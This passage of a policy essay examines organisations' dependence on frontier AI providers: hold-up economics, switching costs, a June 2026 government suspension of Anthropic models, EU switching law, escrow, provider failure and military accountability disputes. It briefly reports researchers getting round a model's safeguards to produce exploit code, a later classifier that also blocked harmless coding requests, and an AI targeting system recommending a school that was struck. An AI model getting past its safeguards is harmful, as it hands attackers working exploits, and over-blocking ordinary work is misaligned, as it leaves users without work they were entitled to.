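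On this view, the hospital group could drop the software firm that supplies its triage screen and assemble its own screen. Its patient database would be harder to replace. *The Headless Firm* acknowledges that the cost of switching such systems can keep much of an organisation's technology tied together, even when other parts come from many suppliers.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect firms to become larger and more centralised. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because so much useful knowledge stays with people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can turn more of this knowledge into data and help headquarters process it. They extend Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to a headquarters with several local managers. In this model, headquarters can coordinate, but managers have more reason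 to invest if they own their local assets, because they could still use those assets if they left.

In their model, central ownership is the better arrangement whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of local units, and K is how many of them headquarters can keep track of. λ is the factor by which running the units together from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort. α is the fraction of the ordinary, uncoordinated return that the manager could get alone. For six emergency departments with α at 0.2, centralising is better if λ exceeds 2.56 when headquarters can track only three departments. If AI lets it track all six, the threshold falls to 1.28. Centralising could still be better below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

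*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the coordination problems that limit the size of human firms may not limit firms of AI agents. If so, an economy of many specialised firms could quite suddenly become one with a few very large firms operating across industries.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has no outside AI provider, a serious omission where a few companies supply the technology. In their model, headquarters owns the information it gathers, but a hospital group's headquarters would rent the AI it needs to use that information. If the group moved triage for all six hospitals into one room and fitted everything to one AI model, it would gain from coordination but have more to lose in a hold-up. It might also have fewer nurses who could manage without the AI. The provider would then take some of the gains from centralising, so a group that expected this might sensibly centralise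 less.

In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has hard-won knowledge, for instance about marketing or supply chains. AI could give a café owner this knowledge and remove much of the reason for belonging to a franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. But the argument requires wide access to AI, and Goldfarb thinks competition between several models would limit developers' ability to centralise power through their platforms. If one provider pulled ahead, the café owner might just end up depending on an AI company instead of a franchise.

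### What has happened to firms so far

Most firms have not used AI widely enough to reorganise around it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reports that 18% of firms in an American survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 used AI in at least one business function, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer. In an Italian survey in the same review, larger firms and exporters were more likely to have adopted AI.

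Usage records are more detailed than surveys, though they usually cover only one provider. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces. Among listed American companies, adopters were larger and more valuable than non-adopters and spent more on research and administration. ChatGPT's output across all customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, output rose about fourfold, so existing customers were also using it more.

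The researchers all worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and they could not see use of rival products, so a bank that ran entirely on Claude could count as a non-adopter. The pattern also does not establish that AI makes firms larger, since large firms may be better able to pay for it and set it up. Chatterji and colleagues also cite work by Kim and Koning on start-ups built around AI, which are smaller and flatter than comparable firms and employ a higher proportion of engineers. An old hospital group may not come to resemble them.

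Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer evidence of centralisation, but most of it predates generative AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to direct its shops, down to when they should mix dough and hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and employment held by businesses with a single shop fell from about half to about a third. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow more in sales than in headcount. "Larger" could therefore refer to either measure. A firm might take over much of its market while employing fewer people than before, in which case their prediction and the one in *The Headless Firm* would each seem partly right.

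Anthropic has an unusually good view of how its customers use AI, yet in May 2026 its institute still listed the concentration of AI use across firms as an open question. There is even less evidence on how many firms use several providers. In Marshall's August survey, 69% of the businesses that had installed OpenAI's agent platform made it their main one, so many of the rest presumably relied on another. However, a second subscription is weak evidence of independence, because the firm may still be unable to move its important work to that provider quickly.

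### Keeping a model or buying together

Williamson's theory suggests bringing work in-house when so much of the investment is specific to one relationship. For the hospital group, that would mean running an open-weight model. The drawback, as Grossman and Hart would expect, is that the developer would have little reason to improve the model for the group.

An in-house model can be useful even if the group hardly ever runs it, because it limits what the provider can charge. Suppose the group has already fitted an open model that would save $12 million over three years and cost $3 million to run, while the rented model would save $15 million. Switching to the open model would leave the group $9 million better off, not counting the money already spent on fitting. The provider can therefore charge no more than $6 million, its original price, before the group leaves.

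But the group first has to set up the fallback. If that also costs $5 million, protection would cost the group as much as the provider could take from it over the whole contract. Some groups would still pay because they expect to renew several times or need a fallback during outages anyway. Others would reasonably accept the risk of going without one.

Joint purchasing could reduce the $5 million cost to each hospital group. Suppose $4 million of it goes on software connections and test cases that many hospitals could use, and $1 million on local training. If forty hospital groups split the common part equally, each would pay $1.1 million in total. They could also negotiate together over notice periods and the prices of later versions. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) includes joint ownership among the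 remedies for opportunism. American hospitals have long bought drugs and supplies through joint purchasing organisations.

The case for forty groups buying frontier models jointly is still theoretical. Each group would be tempted to let the other 39 pay for the test cases. Competition authorities might also object if rivals used the arrangement to coordinate more than their purchasing. The groups can't credibly threaten to take a large joint order elsewhere unless they are ready to switch providers, so their shared preparation probably matters more than the size of the order. And if all forty chose the same model, its mistakes would affect every group.

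### Who should approve each action

Reorganising to get better prices does not settle who decides what the AI may do. A hospital can buy work from outside, but *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that an organisation may still have to answer for the resulting action. Wang (2026) proposes a division of authority on this basis in *Final Authority in AI Governance*.

Providers know the most about what their models can do, and a provider may be the only organisation able to discover in time that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Wang therefore wants providers to set safety rules on which capabilities to release and which dangerous tools to allow. But a provider doesn't know whether a hospital has approved a particular insurer to receive patient files, or who on the night shift may grant an exception, and it avoids most of the consequences if a file goes to the wrong place.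 For these reasons, Wang gives the deployer, in this case the hospital, the final decision on each high-impact action. If an action raises both kinds of risk, the provider and the deployer must both consent.

The deployer needs its own system of approval and evidence for this. Wang favours a design called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches one portable record to each action and has five checkpoints. If an agent proposed sending a patient's file to an outside specialist, the hospital's software would check whether the rules permit the transfer, open a record, note the assumption that the patient had consented, hold the file until an authorised person approved, and record what the agent actually sent. The hospital could keep the same rules and records after changing providers.

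Wang acknowledges that the case is weaker for a deployer that gets nearly everything from one provider, uses AI only for low-risk internal tasks, or is not asked for proof. The paper relies on public documents, which show little about private practice, and on surveys that Wang calls directional. In one, by IBM, two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

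Wang also admits to a possible bias from being closer to this design than to its alternatives, and the comparison of the two approaches does seem to suffer from it. Wang scores them on six criteria, and giving the provider authority scores better on only one, which is spotting dangerous capabilities early. Several of the other criteria, such as working across different vendors' systems, describe what the preferred design was built to do. Wang does say it would count against the thesis if organisations accepted lasting liability and still preferred to leave final authority with the provider. Some organisations probably will prefer that, because it is less work.

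A harder problem is that the right to approve an action only lets the hospital block it. The hospital can stop a file from leaving, but it can't make the provider keep the model running. Approval also suits occasional decisions better than constant ones. A nurse who has to confirm 200 triage proposals in a shift may end up confirming nearly all of them with little review, even though the hospital's records will list each one as checked.

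### Whether a second provider removes the dependence

A second provider that is already fitted and tested reduces hold-up, because the first can't charge much more than the second if they set their prices independently. Sharing suppliers may not weaken this protection much, although both companies could pass on a common chip supplier's price rise to the hospital.

Shared suppliers matter more for continuity. Suppose each provider's service is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If instead a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud company they both use, both will be down at once a little over 0.2% of the time, or about 18 hours a year. The second provider still prevents most of the disruption, but the hospital has neither model for about twenty times as long as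 it had planned for.

An organisation's main and backup AI providers may share a supplier. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, so a hospital that uses Claude with Gemini as its backup has two services that both use Google's chips. The two services would not necessarily fail together, since a company can lose one data centre and keep others running. But in a long chip shortage, both might limit customers' use at the same time.

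Models can also make the same mistakes without sharing equipment, because developers train them on much of the same public text and try to score well on many of the same tests. Suppose each of two models misjudges 5% of patients. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same patient in 25 of every 10,000 cases. If the second model were wrong in half the cases where the first was, that figure would rise to 250. A hospital that used the second model to check the first would be least protected when both gave the same wrong answer, because their agreement would look like confirmation.

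These rates are invented, and the real ones can't be worked out from general benchmark scores, because two models with the same score may fail on the same patients or on different ones. The group could measure the overlap by running both models on its own past cases and counting the errors they share. It could also ask each provider which clouds it uses and whether it can move to another during an outage. Nurses who can still do triage without a model are a fallback that depends on none of these suppliers. To keep that option, the hospital would need to schedule some shifts without the model and pay for the extra staff.

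## What it takes to leave a provider

If a provider treats a hospital group badly, the group can only complain unless it has a second model ready. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that easy exit can weaken voice.

Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about service, and who would have complained most effectively if they had stayed, were the first to move to lorries. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to care whether shippers stayed or left.

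A bank with its own testing team might find within days that a new version of a model had become worse at some task, while a hospital group without one might take months. If the bank moves to another provider without reporting the fault, the old provider loses the customer best able to explain it, and the hospitals keep using the faulty model.

No government covers an AI provider's losses, so losing a big customer hurts. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, and a company growing that fast may barely notice a customer leaving. Hirschman also pointed out that competing firms can keep exchanging dissatisfied customers, so that none loses enough revenue to make it change. That seems quite possible with only two or three providers at the frontier.

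Well-informed customers can also protect other customers. If the bank and the hospitals use the same version and the bank gets a problem fixed by threatening to leave, the hospitals get the fix too. The hospitals gain nothing if the provider can satisfy the bank privately, for instance by offering it a discount or keeping the old version running for the bank alone.

### When switching pays

On cost alone, a customer should switch if

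yearly saving × years of use > switching cost

Suppose the hospital group pays $2 million a year for the model that writes its records, and a rival offers an equally good one for 20% less, a saving of $400,000 a year. Switching would cost $900,000, mostly for new software connections, training and checks of the rival's output against old records. The savings would cover that cost in 2.25 years. Over a three-year planning period, the group would come out $300,000 ahead by leaving.

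The current provider can still overcharge this customer. Spread over three years, the switching cost is $300,000 a year, so the group gains by leaving only if its current bill is more than $300,000 above the rival's $1.6 million. A provider that knew this would cut its price to just under $1.9 million and keep the customer. Moving triage would be even harder to justify, because the earlier example put the cost of refitting it at $5 million, which would take 12.5 years to repay with a saving of $400,000 a year.

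If the group trusts the rival's offer for only one year, the possible overcharge rises to $900,000. That short horizon is reasonable in a market where prices and models change every few months. But frequent new versions also make it cheaper to leave at certain times. When the provider replaces a model, the group has to test a new one whether it stays or goes. If testing the provider's replacement would cost $500,000, leaving costs only $400,000 more than staying and pays for itself in a year, so the group should bargain when a model is being replaced.

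All of this assumes that the customer chooses when to leave. A provider may instead cut the customer off, by its own choice or on a government's orders, or it may run out of money. People often call all of these situations lock-in, but they need different preparations. Low switching costs do little to help a hospital that suddenly loses its model while treating patients, and a promise of notice may be worthless once the provider is bankrupt.

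### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic had no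 reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

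Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

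One customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside, describing its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and has Canadian developers who work from Canada. The order had also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models.

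Lutnick relaxed part of the order on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help with standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria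 for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The legal basis of the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never before used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

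Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not clearly explain why Canadian programmers are excluded.

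Commerce also had to treat use of a model over the internet as an export. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Four members of the House, two from each party, raised some of these objections with Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies, and who would decide when to restore access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not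 need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the legal questions were still open when the models became available again. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a general rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule doesn't settle whether asking a model a question counts as an export.

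### What customers could fall back on

Most customers had alternatives. Anthropic's other models kept running, and customers could use the older Claude Opus 4.8 through the same interface. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were also available.

Moving to another model still took work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every program that could call the suspended models, including those that adopted the latest version automatically, and reroute or disable it. Companies also had to check whether the substitute met their own validation procedures, their promises to customers and the rules of their industry. A hospital might need months to validate a different model for triage, even though it could reroute its software in an afternoon.

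The June order was a mild test of dependence, because the models had been on sale for only three days and few organisations can have rebuilt much around Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claimed that the model was integral to building and operating its platform, but it presumably used an older model until 9 June. Its complaint about losing competitive ground is more plausible, although rivals who had also chosen Fable 5 lost it on the same evening. If the order had covered Opus 4.8 and every earlier Claude model, customers would have lost systems they had spent a year fitting to their work.

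Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned in July. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and sent whatever it blocked to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users reported weaker performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

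### When a government forces the exit

A buyer who leaves by choice can run the old and new models side by side until the new one works. Customers who lost service in June could not. Their complaints to Anthropic were also misdirected, since Anthropic wanted to restore the service as much as they did. Commerce negotiated only with Anthropic, not with its customers.

A second American provider protects a customer less against a US government order than against a price rise. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that during the same fortnight the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so for several days most customers could get neither company's newest model. They got by with older models, but a hospital that had chosen two American providers to avoid relying on a single company would still have depended on the US government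 for access to both.

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that European alarm about this is overblown. On this account, the order was a hasty response to a reported security flaw, made with the only tool the administration had, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without shutting down its most profitable companies. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but a hospital in Lyon would still lose its model if Washington acted in haste. The EU's top digital official had gone to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal promise.

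The next order might also meet less resistance. In June American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, so they had the same reason to protest. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can separate Americans from foreigners next time, it can keep serving Americans, whose complaints Congress is most likely to hear. Some people already suspected that Commerce had singled Anthropic out because of its separate dispute with the Defense Department, and a private letter to one company does little to disprove that.

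### Leaving under the EU Data Act

The EU has made it easier for customers to leave a provider by choice. Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act* (2025) explains that the Data Act has allowed customers of a "data processing service" to switch partway through a subscription since 12 September 2025. The provider can demand at most two months' notice. The move should then take no more than 30 days, unless the two sides need longer, and the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

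The Act doesn't mention AI models in its definition of these services. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* quotes the main test, which is on-demand access over a network to a shared, configurable pool of computing resources. A model that thousands of customers reach through an API probably passes, and so does most software built on one. According to Cooley's *Key takeaways for cloud, SaaS, edge and other digital service providers* (2025), providers outside the EU have the same duties to customers inside it.

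The EU's switching rules have gaps. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* describes an exemption for services custom-built for one customer that the provider doesn't offer at broad commercial scale. A triage model that a provider had heavily adapted for one hospital group might be exempt, so the customer with the most to lose by leaving could have the weakest right to help. The law firm Michalsons also warns that an EU subsidiary may find it harder to rely on the rules if its South African parent bought the service for the whole group than if the subsidiary had signed the contract itself.

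A departing customer can take its input and output data, including metadata, but the provider can withhold material that would reveal its trade secrets. The hospital group would get its own requests and the model's answers. It probably would not get a model trained further on its cases, because that model contains the provider's weights. Companies that rent out basic computing must help a customer reach comparable results on the new service. Software sellers only have to offer open interfaces and a usable export, and nobody is required to make the new provider's model rank chest pain cases in the same order as the old one.

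The Act also phases out the fees that providers charge for switching, as A-Team Insight's *EU Data Act + DORA* notes, and bans them from 12 January 2027. Penalties for ending a contract early don't count as switching fees. If switching fees made up $50,000 of the hospital group's $900,000 cost, the ban would shorten the payback period from 2.25 years to about 2.1. Most of the cost of leaving an AI provider comes from testing and retraining, which rules on data transfer can do little to reduce.

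The provider must erase the customer's data after the export, so the group should first make sure it has its record of the nurses' overrides.

### Notice and suspension clauses

Providers retire old models regularly. As of 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. If the hospital group needs five months to validate a replacement for triage, 60 days' notice would leave it with an untested model or none for about three months. A better clause would make the notice period as long as validation takes.

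Long notice periods require the provider to keep old versions running on chips that could serve newer ones. A provider must also be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. A sensible contract would therefore allow faster withdrawal for a serious safety reason and require the provider to state that reason in writing. The two sides would still argue over what counts as serious, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June.

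Spencer Fane observes that most contracts provide credits for a short outage and a right to terminate for a permanent loss, but an 18-day suspension falls between the two. The firm suggests remedies that increase with the length of a suspension, from notice and reduced fees to help with migration and finally termination. It also recommends that contracts state whether a new safety filter counts as a material change in the service. None of these clauses would shorten a suspension, and a provider's promise to tell customers immediately about any government order would have given them at most 90 minutes' warning.

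### Holding a copy in reserve

In escrow, a software company deposits a copy of its product with a neutral third party, who releases it to the customer if the company goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A similar arrangement could cover a model's weights. The deposit would also need to include the software that runs the model and the classifiers that screen requests to it. Without the classifiers, the customer would receive a model that lacks much of its protection.

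Providers have good reasons to refuse to give customers a copy of a frontier model's weights. The weights are among the most valuable files a company can own, and each copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. A customer such as a hospital group might not be able to run the model anyway, since it would need many scarce chips and people who know how to operate them.

A more realistic version would leave the weights with a standby host, which would run the model for all the provider's customers if the provider could not. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Claude through their clouds, so a host would not have to build the service from scratch. But two of those companies sell competing frontier models and might not be eager to serve a rival's customers well.

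Escrow would have been useless to foreign customers in June, because sending them the weights would have been much more clearly an export than answering their questions over the internet.

If the hospital group keeps an open-weight model as a fallback against price rises, it could also use that model after an export order or a provider's bankruptcy. For full protection, the group must run the model on its own machines, because the Commerce Department could also send an export order to an American cloud company hosting it. For triage, the group would need to know in advance which patients this weaker model misjudges and how many extra nurses to have on duty the night of the switch.

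### If the provider fails

A provider could go bankrupt while its service was still profitable to run. If the 85% gross margin that SemiAnalysis estimated for API sales applied to all of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate, six months of service would cost about $6 billion and bring in about $40 billion. Bankruptcy is more likely to come from commitments to buy computing, which in Anthropic's case exceed $900 billion. Whoever took charge of a bankrupt provider would want to keep selling access and stop paying to develop the next model. The margin could be much thinner by then, since the provider might have failed because a rival forced prices down.

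So the hospital group might not lose its model overnight, but no one would be improving it, the company's best engineers would be leaving, and perhaps no one would be updating its safeguards against new attacks. A buyer might then take over the company and raise the price. American bankruptcy law lets a business that licenses software keep using it even if the bankrupt owner abandons the contract. But it doesn't make the owner go on running a service, so a customer that has only sent requests to the provider's computers would have little to keep using. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that wouldn't help customers after the company closed.

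Governments have dealt with a similar problem in banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators have required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. A bank must identify the operations the economy can't do without and list the staff, computer systems and contracts each one needs. It must then show how those operations would continue while the rest of the bank closed, including how they would be funded and how the bank would keep suppliers from ending their contracts.

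An AI provider could write much the same plan. The provider would list the hospitals, banks and public services that can't stop using its models at short notice, set aside enough money to run the models for several months, and name a host that had practised taking over. It would also need agreements with its chip and cloud suppliers, and a way to keep the few dozen people who know how to operate the system.

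Plans for a bank's failure work partly because a public body has the legal power to carry them out. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control, moved the deposits to a temporary bank it ran, and gave customers access to their money on Monday. No public body has equivalent powers over an AI provider. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to plan how they would leave important technology suppliers, but each firm has to arrange its own move, and the act doesn't cover hospitals.

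The case for copying the whole banking regime is weaker, because an AI provider's failure would affect others differently from a bank's. Depositors who fear for their money can bring down a sound bank in a day, and a failed bank's unpaid debts can ruin others. An AI provider holds no deposits, and if it failed, its customers would lose a service they could mostly replace over time. The requirement to identify critical customers and keep them supplied still seems worth borrowing, since it would cost little compared with a training run.

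Authorities may not follow even a good plan when a provider fails. Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank collapsed in March 2023 they arranged a sale to its main rival, UBS, instead. A government with a failing AI provider might well do the same, because a rival laboratory would have the engineers and chips to keep the models running. The hospital group would still have its triage model, but in a market with two or three frontier providers it would have lost one of the few it could threaten to switch to.

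## Who must answer to whom

A hospital group that can't easily leave its AI provider depends on someone else being able to make the provider explain itself. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

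Suppose a patient with chest pain waits four hours in the group's emergency department and dies. The hospital regulator can demand the records, question the medical director, decide whether the triage was adequate and fine the group. If the AI model gave the patient too low a priority, the medical director can explain why the hospital bought the model and how the nurse used it, but not why the model produced that priority. The provider might know more, but the hospital regulator has no power to question it.

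Transparency is only part of accountability. A provider that publishes the error rates of its hospital triage model is transparent, even if nobody can make it explain a bad result. Liability is a duty to pay for harm. The provider could pay a patient's family in a private settlement without explaining what happened, and a regulator could question and ban a provider that owed nobody any money. Control is the power to decide what happens, or to stop it. A nurse who can overrule the model has some control over triage even if nobody asks about the nurse's decisions, while a regulator usually gets involved only after the decision.

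### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came into dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military's use of Claude. The existing terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail.

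In autumn 2025 the US defence department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company on 24 February that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

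On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even for work unrelated to defence. Within days, other agencies stopped using Claude, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and had no part in the dispute.

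In a four-page memo setting out the department's reasons, Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war, had demanded an approval role in operations, and had become hostile in the press. The claim about an approval role referred to a meeting at which, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on broader grounds. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool leaves the military unsure what it can rely on.

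Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It also could not see what the department asked Claude. The limits were therefore only written promises, and Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken them.

The department has a good argument about who should decide, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Anthropic's claim that Claude was unreliable is easier to defend against this argument, since a crane maker also states a maximum load without taking control of the building site. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, which is a moral refusal. Any supplier may refuse on moral grounds, and the courts had to decide what the government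 could do in response.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The statute in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin saw no sign that Anthropic would. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

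On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerns the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not read the act's verbs as requiring bad intent. To "deny" a function, for instance, meant only to decline to allow it, so the majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), they thought the restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. They also rejected the free-speech claim because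 they traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. This is a serious problem because nearly every software licence forbids something. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's concern about AI itself is harder to dismiss. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk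 Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act. Lin's ruling against the government's other measures remained in effect after the appeal decision.

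The department had to account for itself in these cases. It handed over its records, answered questions and lost the California case. But Lin did not rule until six months after the president's order, and neither court could decide whether the military ought to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Only Congress could make Anthropic's two limits law, and they would then bind the department whichever provider it used.

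### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg they blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a summary of Bloomberg's investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's AI targeting system, had recommended the school as a target.

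Three organisations can each explain part of what happened. Anthropic supplied Claude, which ran inside the targeting system. Palantir, the software company that makes Maven, was the integrator, which means it combined models and data into a working product. The military chose the targets and fired the missiles.

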